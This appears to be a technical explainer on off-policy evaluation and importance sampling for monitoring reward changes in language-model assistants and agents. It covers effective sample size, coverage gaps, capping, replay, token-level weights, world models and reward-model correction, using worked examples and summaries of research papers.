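
In a task with several turns, the weights multiply. If the next response always has an expected squared weight of 1.05, whatever has happened before, the expected squared weight of the whole episode is 1.05 to the power of the number of turns. Even a small difference between policies can produce a factor of 1.05. For example, the current policy might choose evenly between two kinds of answer while the baseline chooses them with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39.

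| Expected squared weight per turn | ESS share after 1 turn | 5 turns | 20 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 1.05 | 95% | 78% | 38% | 0.8% |
| 2 (the running example) | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |

Jiang and Li warn that the variance of importance sampling "easily grows exponentially" with the length of the task, even with per-decision weights. The table helps explain why Voloshin and colleagues found that lengthening a task harmed the estimates less than making the policies more different. When the factor is very close to 1, even a hundred turns leave a usable share, but when it is 2, five turns are too many.

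A version of this problem arises within a single language model response, because a response is a long sequence of word fragments. *Power-SMC* (2026), a paper on sampling from such models, notes that weighting long sequences all at once produces weights with extremely high variance.

### Why KL divergence does not determine reliability

Developers of language models often have a different measure of distance at hand, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average logarithm of the weight over the actions that the target policy would take:

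KL = Σₐ π(a) · log w(a)

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the one it started from, so the training records often already include this divergence. However, the ESS share can't be calculated from the KL divergence alone.

For one family of weights it does. If the log of the weight follows a normal distribution with variance σ² under the logging policy, its mean must be −σ²/2 to make the average weight 1. The expected squared weight is then exp(σ²) and the KL divergence is σ²/2, so

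ESS share = exp(−2 KL)

This result follows from Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula for two normal distributions with the same spread. Log-normal weights are a natural first guess for long tasks because the log of the total weight is a sum of many small contributions.

A best-of-n policy draws n responses from a reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that its KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and its chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The ESS share is the reciprocal of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, so it is at least (2n − 1)/n².

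| n | KL divergence | ESS share of best-of-n | Share if the weights were log-normal | Highest share possible at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% | 53% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

At n = 16 the share is almost five times what the log-normal formula gives. Choosing the best of 16 can't make any response more than 16 times as likely, so no weight exceeds 16, while log-normal weights have no upper limit.

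The table assumes that rewards vary continuously and that no two responses tie. The divergence is smaller when there are fewer distinct responses. If the reference policy gives only two answers, each equally likely, best-of-16 almost always picks the better one, and the share is about 50%. The upper bound in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which uses the reference policy's probability of the chosen response, puts the KL divergence at no more than 0.69 in this case, instead of 1.84.

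The last column of the table comes from the inequality exp(KL) ≤ 1 + χ² in *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020). A large KL divergence therefore guarantees a low ESS share, but the share can also be low when the divergence is small. Suppose the baseline asks a clarifying question in 1% of cases, the current policy does so in one in a million, and they otherwise behave alike. The KL divergence is only 0.08, and the log-normal formula gives a share of 85%. The actual share is 1%, because each clarifying question has a weight of 10,000.

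A low share does not always mean a bad estimate, though. In this example, a log of 10,000 records will almost certainly contain no clarifying questions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, leaving out these questions changes the estimate of average reward by about 0.01 at most. The omission would matter much more if the rare action did serious harm.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, find that sample sizes based on the variance are often far larger than good performance requires. They show that about exp(KL) records are necessary and sufficient if the log of the weight stays close to its average under the target policy. One of their examples is equivalent to a task with 100 turns and two options at each, where the logging policy picks the first option half the time and the target policy picks it 70% of the time. The KL rule gives about 3,700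 episodes, though it is only accurate to within a factor of about 50 here, while the variance gives 2.8 million. In *Importance Sampling* (2015), the required number of records grows linearly with the chi-squared divergence and exponentially with the KL divergence.

The 12% ESS share for best-of-16 applies to a forward estimate, in which the reference policy produced the log. A monitor would instead have the best-of-16 policy's log and estimate the reference policy's value. Let u be a response's rank among those the reference policy would write, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Its weight in the backward estimate is 1/(16u¹⁵), which becomes enormous for poor responses. The expected squared weight is infinite, so the ESS share tends to zero as the log grows. With 10,000 logged requests, there is an 86% chance that no response comes from the lower half of what the reference policy would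 have written. Mroueh's bound on the KL divergence in this direction is 12.2 at n = 16.

Training with a KL penalty is less extreme. According to Mroueh, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(βr) and rescales the result, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest weight is then at most exp(β) times the smallest, which is about 150 times for β = 5 and 22,000 times for β = 10.

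### Missing coverage

Suppose an update makes the assistant give only short answers. The baseline would give full answers 60% of the time, but the June log contains no full answers. Every record is a short answer with a weight of 0.4 / 1 = 0.4.

The baseline's true value is still 0.72, which is 0.12 higher than the current policy's 0.60. The plain estimate of the baseline's value is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which makes it look far worse than the current policy. The self-normalised estimate is 0.60, which makes the two policies look equal. High variance could alert a developer by making estimates erratic, but both of these estimates are stable from week to week, and a larger log only narrows their error bars around the wrong values. The ESS share is also 100%, because the weights are all equal.

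*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) studies this failure in systems that show users ranked lists. Such systems often produce the same list every time in a given situation, because choosing randomly among so many possible lists is inefficient and risky. In a small example with three items, the logging policy always shows one of the six possible orderings, and the new policy shows that ordering with probability 0.1. Plain importance sampling counts the other five as earning nothing, so it underestimates the new policy when rewards can't be negative. An assistant that always picks its most probable response creates the same kind of log.

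If the recorded probabilities are correct, an average weight of 0.4 instead of 1 means that 60% of the baseline's behaviour is absent from the log. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the baseline's value is between 0.24 and 0.24 + 0.60 = 0.84. No method can narrow that range using this log without further assumptions.

### When a good effective sample size is misleading

A log can lack important actions even when the logging policy sometimes takes them. In the original example, the current policy gives full answers with probability 0.2, so ten records will contain none about 11% of the time. When that happens, every weight is 0.5, the ESS is at its maximum of 10, and the self-normalised estimate is again 0.60.

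*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, a 2025 textbook, estimates the mean of the part of a normal distribution above 5, using samples from the whole distribution. Samples below 5 have a weight of zero, and many small runs contain nothing else, so their effective sample size (ESS) can't be calculated. The failure is easy to see in this example, whereas with the assistant nothing looks wrong.

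Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a more extreme case, in which the logging policy takes each of a million possible actions equally often. The target policy takes one of them about half the time and spreads the rest evenly. A log of 10,000 records has a 1% chance of containing that one action. If the log doesn't contain it, every weight is 0.5 and the ESS share is 100%. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Methods for Parameter Estimation* (2021) gives an alternative ESS, the sum of the weights divided by the largest one, but it would also be 10,000 here. Chatterjee and Diaconis normally recommend a closely related check, the largest weight's share of the total, and they present this case as one where it fails.

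We can see the problem from the average weight in these cases, since it is 0.5 instead of 1. The average weight is less useful when the missing actions are rare but important, as in the example with clarifying questions, where it would be 0.99.

The estimated standard error is computed from the same records, so it can be misleading for the same reason. Chatterjee and Diaconis tested it on their example with 100 choices, setting every reward to 1 so that the true value was 1. An episode typical of the logging policy has a weight of about 0.00016, while one typical of the target policy has a weight of about 3,700 and appears roughly once in 25,000 logged episodes. In logs of up to a million episodes, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the actual error was large.

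*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the derivation of the standard ESS formula relies on several rough approximations. The original definition compares the variance of the weighted estimate with that of an ordinary average of samples from the target distribution. The formula drops the weighted estimate's bias, which can be large in small samples. Its result is always at least 1, so it can't indicate infinite variance. It also ignores the rewards, so the assistant's ESS is the same for task success, user rating and brevity, although the estimate could be good for one and useless for another. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) likewise concludes that the ESS alone can't show how accurate an estimate is for a given function. The formula also ignores how varied the records are, so if one user sends the same request a thousand times,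 it counts a thousand records.

Unlike in many other uses of importance sampling, the developer of a monitored model can still run the target policy, which is the baseline model. The developer can run it on a sample of June's requests without showing the responses to anyone, and calculate how likely the current policy would have been to give each response. The average weight of the baseline's responses estimates 1 + χ² directly, because the average of w under the target policy equals the average of w² under the logging policy. In the running example it would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2. If the current policy never gave full answers, 60% of the baseline's responses would have a probability of zero under it, and the developer would see that the logs don't cover them. In a task with several turns, the developer can only check the next response to a logged conversation, because nobody knows how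 the user would have replied to the baseline.

### Remedies and their costs

Capping the weights at 2 in the original example lowers the weight of a full answer from 3 to 2. The standard deviation of the estimate from a single record drops from 0.84 to 0.52, but its average drops from 0.72 to 0.56. The baseline then looks worse than the current policy, which scores 0.64, even though it is better. A larger log reduces the variance but not the bias, so in this example the cap lowers the total error only for logs of up to 17 records. A developer who uses a cap should raise it as data accumulates.

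Self-normalising the capped weights would bring the average back to about 0.70. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* notes that self-normalised estimates can have less variance than an ordinary average of samples from the target. But when coverage is poor, these estimates move towards the logging policy's value, so a monitor would report no change when the policies differ most.

Per-decision weighting multiplies each reward only by the weights of turns up to and including its own, so it mainly helps with early rewards. With an expected squared weight of 1.05 per turn, the ESS is 78% of the sample size for a reward at turn 5 but 0.8% for one at turn 100. Per-decision weighting therefore does almost nothing if the assistant's main reward is task success, which the developer can score only at the end.

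Marginalised weights avoid the long product. Each weight is the ratio of how often the two policies reach a given situation, by any route, multiplied by the weight of the latest action only. Suppose an assistant can repair a spreadsheet in many orders. If only the spreadsheet's current state affects what happens next, the evaluator doesn't need to weight each path separately.

But the developer has to learn the ratio from data, and the description of the situation must include everything that matters. In their benchmark, Voloshin and colleagues found that a method of this kind did well on long tasks whose situations fit in a table. With pixels as input, it could do worse than other direct methods because it needed a suitable measure of similarity between images. For a conversation, the complete description is the whole history, including every earlier response. The ratio for a whole history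 equals the product of all the earlier weights, so using it doesn't reduce the variance. Replacing the history with a summary does, but it adds bias if the summary leaves out something relevant.

Tanaka and colleagues apply a related idea to ranked lists, weighting each item by the probability that a user clicks it under the new policy divided by that probability under the old one. Users sometimes click items far down a list, so these weights can be finite even if the system always shows the same list. In the example with three items, they are 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4. The method is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy also has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what happens after a click doesn't depend on the other items shown. It also requires accurate ratios of click probabilities, which the developer usually has to estimate. Users of an assistant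 that gives one answer don't have a list of items to choose from.

A reward model also reduces noise, but the estimate for actions missing from the log depends entirely on the model's prediction. If the June log has only short answers and the model predicts a reward of 0.7 for full ones, the doubly robust estimate is 0.66. If the correct prediction was 0.8, the log contains no data that would reveal the error.

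Developers can ensure coverage by randomising which policy handles each task, provided they set this up before collecting the data. At the start of each task, the system could choose the baseline with 5% probability and the current policy otherwise. The logging policy is then a mixture that produces any given episode at least 5% as often as the baseline would, so no weight can exceed 20 and the ESS share in a large log is at least 5%, however many turns a task has. If the current policy gives only short answers, the mixture raises the ESS share for one-turn requests to 8%, and the log now includes full answers. The log must record each episode's probability under the mixture, not just under the model that answered.

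This arrangement is the small permanent A/B test described earlier, with the same drawbacks but a better use of its data. Analysing only the baseline's 5% of tasks would always give a share of 5%. The weighted estimate also uses the other 95%, which raises the share to 54% in the original example.

### Choosing the logging policy

In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) work out which logging policy gives the smallest error. They consider single decisions with a reward of 0 or 1, such as whether a user plays a recommended song, and use the plain estimator. One simulation had 10,000 possible actions, and the target policy chose equally among the best ten. When the logging policy chose equally among the ten actions with the highest predicted reward, 1,000 records gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a policy that chose equally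 among all 10,000 actions.

The best policy depends on what the developer knows beforehand. If both the target policy and the rewards are unknown, uniform choice gives the smallest worst-case error. If only the target policy is known, the safest choice is to run the target policy itself. If the rewards are known as well, the logging policy should take each action in proportion to

π(a) · √r(a)

where r(a) is the probability of a reward. Suppose two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the best logging policy takes the first with probability 0.96. If the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, the figure is 0.25. In both cases the log gives a more precise estimate than running the target policy would, and the logging policy earns more while collecting it. To evaluate several possible targets from one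 log, the developer replaces π(a) with the square root of the average of π(a)² over the targets.

In practice the rewards are only predictions, and their errors make the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than one obtained by running the target policy. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend pulling each prediction towards the average for its situation, by an amount that depends on how well earlier predictions matched observed rewards.

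Douglas and colleagues also tested simpler policies, with 100,000 actions and a target policy that chooses equally among 200 of them. With 1,000 records, choosing equally among the 181 actions with the highest predicted reward gave a mean squared error of about 0.00004. The best softmax policy, which gives every action some probability and favours those with higher predicted rewards, had an error about 50 times as large. The narrower policy did better because its lower variance outweighed the bias from omitting some actions. But the researchers point out that such a log contains no information about the omitted actions, and that more data will not remove the bias.

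These results come from theory and simulation, and none of the experiments involve live users or multi-turn tasks. A monitor does meet one of the conditions, since its target, the baseline, is known in advance. If the assistant's average rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 were probabilities of success, then under the formula it would give full answers with probability 0.63, close to the baseline's 0.6. Logging this way would mostly undo the update, so the results are more useful for deciding how to randomise a small share of traffic than for choosing how the whole product should behave.

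### What to check before reading the estimate

The developer can make the following checks before looking at the estimated reward, so that a plausible answer doesn't tempt them to accept weak data. The middle column gives the readings for the ten June records. If a check fails, the monitor should report that no estimate is available, because missing coverage could produce a value close to the current policy's.

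| Check | Ten June records | How to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Logged probabilities against those recalculated from the stored model | 0.8 and 0.2, as logged | If they differ, the weights are wrong and the remaining checks are unreliable. |
| Average weight | 1.25 | It should be close to 1, give or take about 0.3 with only ten records. A value well below 1 suggests missing actions. |
| Average weight of new responses drawn from the baseline | 2.0 | This estimates 1 + χ². Responses that the current policy would almost never give show what the log lacks. |
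| ESS | 5.4 | It should be close to the number of records divided by the previous reading, here 10 / 2 = 5. A much higher ESS suggests that the log has missed the large weights. |
| Largest weight as a share of the total | 24% | Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a threshold such as 1%. At 24%, one record has too much influence. |
| Share of the total weight removed by a cap | 0%, as there is no cap | A large share means that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of cap. |
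| The same readings for each turn and each kind of request | One turn, one kind of request | A good overall figure can hide a late turn or a group of users with almost no usable data. |

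## Estimating reward for language models and agents

Rerunning an old version of a news recommender shows which stories it would pick, but not whether readers would click on them. Part of an assistant's reward, however, doesn't depend on how users react. A program can test whether a repaired formula works and measure how long the answer is, and a judge model can score the text. The developer can therefore run the March model on June's requests, score its responses without showing them to anyone, and average the scores without importance weights. Off-policy estimation is necessary only for rewards that come from users or from events in the world, which the developer can't replay.

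### Replaying requests through the earlier model

Suppose the developer replays 5,000 of June's requests, and the baseline scores 0.72 for task success and 0.50 for brevity. The developer has to estimate the baseline's user ratings by reweighting June's ratings.

| | Current policy, June | Baseline on June's requests | How the developer gets the baseline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.65 | 0.72 | Replay |
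| User rating | 0.80 | 0.60, standard error 0.10 | Importance weights |
| Brevity | 0.50 | 0.50 | Replay |
| Reward | 0.68 | 0.66, standard error 0.03 | Weighted sum |

The rating counts for 0.3 of the reward, so its standard error of 0.10 contributes only 0.03 to the standard error of the total. The two rewards are too close to tell apart, but the drop in task success is clear because 5,000 replayed requests give that figure a standard error of less than 0.01. Estimating the whole reward with importance weights would have hidden the drop.

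The developer could also train a model to predict how users would rate the replayed responses, and use it in a doubly robust estimate. The estimate requires the average predicted reward over every response the baseline might write. This average can't be calculated exactly for text, but a few replayed responses per request are enough to estimate it without bias.

In longer tasks, replay works only until the baseline gives a different reply, because the user's next logged message may no longer fit. Tool calls are also hard to replay, because a web search may return different pages today and resending an email has real consequences. The developer can give the baseline the recorded tool results, but only while it makes the same calls that the current policy made.

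### Tokens, whole responses and coarse choices

To use importance weights for the remaining signals, the developer must decide what counts as an action. A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The weight of a response is therefore the product of its token weights:

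w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Treating each token as a separate action does not help if the reward arrives at the end of the response, because the per-decision estimator still uses the importance weight of the whole response.

Suppose the KL divergence of the baseline from the current policy is 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). This difference is small, about the same as choosing between two words with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 instead of 0.5 each. Over 500 tokens, it adds up to 5 nats. If the weights are log-normal, the ESS share is then exp(−2 × 5), or about 0.005%.

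| Length of response | KL divergence | ESS share if the weights are log-normal | Highest share possible at this KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.01 | 98% | 99% |
| 50 tokens | 0.5 | 37% | 61% |
| 500 tokens | 5 | 0.005% | 0.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 20 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

At 500 tokens, a million logged responses would be about as informative as 45 from the baseline. Real weights need not be log-normal, but no distribution with the same divergence would give a share above 0.7% (last column). To keep the log-normal share at 10% or more, the divergence would have to stay below about 0.0023 nats per token.

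Researchers who use these weights in training have the same problem. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, use importance weights in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example responses before reinforcement learning. Another model wrote the examples, so they give more weight to text that the model in training would be likely to produce itself. They compare three versions:

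- One weight for the whole response, equal to the product of all its token weights.
- A separate weight for each token, equal to the product of the weights of the tokens after it, with an optional discount.
- One weight for each block of consecutive tokens, equal to the product of the weights of the tokens after the block, again with an optional discount.

The second version multiplies the weights over the rest of the response, whereas the per-decision estimator multiplies them up to the reward. This is meant to reduce a token's influence if the model would be unlikely to continue from it as the example does. Zhang and colleagues use blocks to make the weights more stable, but the weight for an early block is still a product over nearly the whole response. They also clip the token ratios and the final weights, which limits the variance more directly.

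The method improved the models' results after reinforcement learning. In one case, a small model's first-attempt success rate on logic puzzles rose from 13.1% to 38.3%. This is good evidence that clipped weights are useful for training, where updates made with biased weights can still improve the model. A monitor, however, has to estimate the value itself, and clipping can shift that estimate by an unknown amount.

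The third option is to define the action as a coarse choice, such as whether to give a short or a full answer. If the current policy gives a full answer with probability 0.2 and the baseline does so with probability 0.6, every full answer has a weight of 3, however it is worded. This weight is the average of the weights of the individual full answers, so the variation among them disappears, and the ESS share in the running example returns to 50%.

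The coarse estimate also assumes that, for a given choice, both policies' responses earn the same average reward. Suppose the update also made the explanations worse, so the current policy's full answers earn 0.7 while the baseline's still earn 0.8. The current policy's value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 and the baseline's is 0.72. But the log contains only the current policy's full answers, so the coarse estimate of the baseline's value approaches 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.66. The estimated loss therefore includes the 0.04 from giving fewer full answers but not the other 0.06 from worse explanations.

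Coarse actions therefore work best for products in which one component chooses the tool or style and a fixed model writes the text. When an update retrains the whole model, the estimate applies to a hypothetical policy that chooses like the baseline and writes like the current model. This estimate can still help explain a fall in reward, and the developer can replay requests to check whether the wording has changed too.

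### Errors in the recorded probabilities

Importance weights for tokens or whole responses require the exact probability with which the serving software chose each token, but several common settings make the recorded probability wrong.

With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.6, the log may record 0.6, but the correct probability is 1 because the software was certain to choose it. The log then lacks coverage, as it would under any deterministic policy, even though the recorded probabilities make the token choices look random.

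Truncated sampling has a milder version of the same problem. The software discards the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the rest so that their probabilities add up to 1. If the tokens it keeps have a total probability of 0.98 on average, and the log records the probabilities from before rescaling, each recorded probability is about 2% too low. Over 500 tokens, the true probability of the response is roughly 24,000 times the recorded one, and the weight is too large by the same factor unless the baseline's probabilities contain a matching error. The temperature setting, which makes sampling more or less random, also changes every probability, so the calculation must include it.

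Truncation also removes coverage. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) notes that a language model's output layer gives every possible response a probability above zero, so one model's responses always cover another's. This no longer holds if a product truncates those probabilities, because truncation sets some of them to zero. If the baseline would sometimes choose a token that the current policy's software always discards at that position, the log contains no responses with that token there.

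Numerical differences are harder to notice. The software that serves users and the software that trains the model may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so they can give the same token slightly different probabilities. These errors build up over a response. If each token's log probability has an independent random error of 0.02, the error over 500 tokens is about 0.45, and a typical weight is wrong by a factor of about 1.6. A consistent error of only 0.002 per token adds up to 1, which makes the weight wrong by a factor of 2.7. These figures are illustrative, and real errors depend on the system's software and hardware.

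A developer can measure the mismatch by comparing logged probabilities with recalculated ones, as in the earlier check. Their ratio should be exactly 1 for every response, so any departure comes from numerical error or a wrong sampling setting. For the reward estimate, the logging probability should come from the software that chose the tokens, and the baseline's probability should come from the same software with the baseline's own sampling settings. Recalculating the probabilities in the training software would add that software's rounding errors to the weights.

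Agents add another complication because software may change an action before carrying it out. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives an example from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent was already at the bin when it wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which the environment didn't allow. The software replaced this with the allowed command that seemed most similar, "go to cabinet 1", and the agent walked away from the bin. The exact probability of the executed command is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that the software would convert into it, which is impractical to calculate. If both policies use the same conversion software, the developer can avoid the sum by treating that software as part of the environment and the agent's original text as the action.

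### A health coach with eight possible actions

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) used coarse actions to evaluate a language-model product from its logs. The product is a health coach that runs on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model, and discusses data that users upload from their wearable devices. At each turn, the coach can search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and its answer can be concise or detailed, which gives eight combinations of tool and style.

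Seven students used the coach for 350 turns over 23 sessions and rated 280 of the turns. The log did not contain the probability of each choice, so Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to predict the tool and the style from the conversation and the user's characteristics, and used the predictions as logging probabilities. They multiplied the tool weight by the style weight and capped the result at 50, which affected at most about one turn in the log.

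They used self-normalised importance sampling to estimate an objective score, which combined tool success with a small measure of engagement. They used a doubly robust estimator for user satisfaction, with a correction for missing ratings. If a user had a 50% chance of rating a turn, for example, the correction would count the prediction error on that turn twice when the user rated it. The office assistant would need this correction too, because users who rate an answer may differ from those who don't.

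The combined score weighted satisfaction, tool success and engagement at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for users with high health literacy, and at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for other users.

| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Follow simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
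| Adjust the rules for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool had the highest combined score, although it had the lowest objective score and almost the lowest satisfaction. Ozolcer and Bae explain that the columns use different weights and estimators, so they don't sum. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the signals are combined. The intervals also overlap substantially.

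Results differed widely between users, which the average did not show. Compared with never using a tool, always using one raised the objective score by 0.595 for people with high health literacy and low confidence in their own abilities, and lowered it by 0.315 for people with low literacy and high confidence. Satisfaction in the second group fell by 1.436 standard deviations. However, the study divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had only one member. These results are a good reason to report groups separately, but they are weak evidence of what such users want in general.

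The reconstructed probabilities are another weakness. On average, the tool classifier's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157. An error of that size could turn a true probability of 0.30 into 0.14, which would roughly double the weight. Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that such errors can bias the estimates and that their sample is small and demographically narrow. They also evaluate each turn separately and do not claim to estimate a policy's value over a whole conversation.

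The study describes the method as stable enough to guide further development without new user trials. It shows that someone can run these estimators on a real assistant's logs, but not that the estimates are right, since nobody tested the winning policy on users.

### Simulating the environment for an agent

For agents that take many steps, some researchers avoid importance weights by simulating the target policy in a learned model of the environment, called a world model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* describes ADWM, a diffusion world model that simulates what an agent would see after each action, such as the next page of an online shop.

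ADWM represents each observation as a list of 64 numbers. To predict the next one, it starts with random noise and removes it in 50 steps, guided by the history, the latest action and the agent under evaluation. An adapter converts the result into a form the agent can read, and the agent chooses its next action. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode has ended. Because ADWM generates the whole observation at once, an early mistake in one word can't spread to the words after it, although errors can still build up from one observation to the next.

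The researchers trained the model on between 256 and 744 logged episodes per setting, in four simulated environments. The agents answered questions that required several searches, carried out science tasks, did household tasks or shopped online. To create policies of different quality, they replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of an agent's actions with random ones. They compared the estimated ranking of the policies with the ranking by true score.

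The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means the order is exactly right. Self-normalised importance sampling reached 0.48, fitted Q evaluation 0.10, the direct method −0.07, the doubly robust method −0.15 and plain importance sampling −0.61. With half of the actions random, the largest logarithm of an episode's weight ranged from 18 to 35 across environments, compared with 5 nats in the 500-token example. For one question-answering agent, the doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰.

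This comparison puts the weighted methods at a greater disadvantage than a well-prepared monitor would. The researchers collected the logs with greedy decoding, so the recorded token probabilities were only substitutes for the true ones, and the logs lacked coverage from the start. Most of the correlations are also based on only five points each, and the 95% interval for one household agent runs from −0.91 to 1.00.

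The estimated scores are far from the true ones, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. The table gives the scores with no random actions and with only random actions.

| Agent | True score | ADWM's estimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.165 → 0.065 | 0.508 → 0.364 | 0.90 |
| Science tasks | 0.141 → 0.016 | 0.589 → 0.478 | 0.82 |
| Household tasks, first version | 0.153 → 0.000 | 0.554 → 0.541 | 0.67 |
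| Household tasks, third version | 0.250 → 0.000 | 0.792 → 0.778 | 0.80 |
| Online shopping | 0.073 → 0.032 | 0.484 → 0.458 | 0.90 |

Every estimate in the table is too high by about 0.3 or more. Successes were rare, so the researchers showed the model each successful episode five times as often during training, which likely contributed to the error. If a developer compared such an estimate of the baseline's reward with the current policy's measured reward, the monitor would show a large decline even if reward had not fallen.

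Running both policies inside the world model would cancel any error they share. This might work for the question-answering and science agents, because the estimated fall in score is close to the true one. For the third household agent, though, the true score fell by 0.250 and the estimate by only 0.014, so a monitor that used this model would miss almost the entire decline.

The paper cautions that its rank correlations do not show whether the absolute values are right. It also reports that the model's errors on held-out data had no consistent relation to the accuracy of the final estimates, so a developer can't rely on an ordinary test of the world model to find the bias. The method doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities and avoids the variance of the weights, but the size of its bias is unknown without live tests.

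### Keeping the reward model accurate

Replay and simulation both need a way to score responses. If they use a learned reward model, it has usually been trained on responses from an earlier policy, and its scores may become less accurate as the policy changes. Training can then raise the score while people like the responses less, a form of reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues try to prevent this with the same importance weights that a monitor uses.

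A standard reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same request, with a label for the one that people prefer. It gives each response a score R, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is assumed to be

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(x, a) − R(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training minimises the average of −log P over the labelled pairs. To make the model accurate for the current policy π instead of the policy μ that wrote the pairs, Ackermann and colleagues multiply each pair's term by

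w = [π(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × [π(b|x) / μ(b|x)]

This requires no new labels, but each weight now covers two responses. If each response contributes 5 nats, the total is 10 and the log-normal ESS share is about two billionths. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness because it grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

In practice, they therefore replace w with

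[w / (0.9 + 0.1w)]^0.001

The modified weight can't exceed 1.0023, however large w is. It is still 0.99 for a pair that has become 22,000 times less likely, so almost every pair counts nearly the same as it did before the correction.

The complete method still gave better results than standard training. It retrains the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, then continues training. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, a larger reward model was used in place of human judges to compare each summary with a reference. Summaries from a language model with 1 billion parameters won 62.9% of the comparisons after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the complete method, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judgements instead, the figures were 57.0% and 70.4%.

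The weights may have contributed little to this improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty so that, after each round, it keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of its original starting point. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately, with one run per version.

| Training method | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| Standard, with the new KL penalty | 67.5% |
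| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement. The remaining difference is 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points, while results in the main experiment typically varied by two or three points between runs. Retraining the reward model with every weight set to 1 would have tested the correction more directly, but the comparison doesn't include this. The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which each action is two numbers. Ackermann and colleagues used the weights there without flattening them, and the corrected reward model led to a nearly optimal policy while standard training stalled.

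A reward model used for monitoring has to be accurate on both policies' responses. Reweighting March's labels towards June's responses could make it less accurate on March's responses, and the labels contain little information about kinds of response the March model rarely wrote. The developer can get that information by having people compare the current policy's responses with the baseline's replayed responses to the same June requests. Even a few hundred comparisons would show whether the reward model favours one policy more than people do.

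## Telling a changed policy from a changed environment

Once the developer scores March's and June's responses by the same rule, a change in average reward must come from the policy or from its environment. The environment here means the users, the requests they send and the reward that a given response earns. With the month as a subscript, the total change splits into two parts:

V_June(current) − V_March(baseline) = [V_June(current) − V_June(baseline)] + [V_June(baseline) − V_March(baseline)]

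The first bracket is the policy part, which compares the two policies on the same June users. The second is the environment part, which compares the baseline in June with the baseline in March. V_June(current) and V_March(baseline) come from plain averages of the logs, and V_June(baseline) comes from the backward estimate.

### Two falls from 0.62 to 0.58

Suppose reward dropped from 0.62 in March to 0.58 in June. The table uses illustrative figures to split this drop for two possible backward estimates.

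| | Baseline would earn 0.55 today | Baseline would earn 0.63 today |
|---|---|---|
| Policy part | 0.58 − 0.55 = +0.03 | 0.58 − 0.63 = −0.05 |
| Environment part | 0.55 − 0.62 = −0.07 | 0.63 − 0.62 = +0.01 |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.04 |

If the baseline would earn 0.55, the requests have become harder or the users stricter, and the update has made up for part of the loss. A rollback would lower reward by another 0.03. If the baseline would earn 0.63, the update caused the whole fall and a rollback could recover 0.05, although the decision to roll back also depends on other factors.

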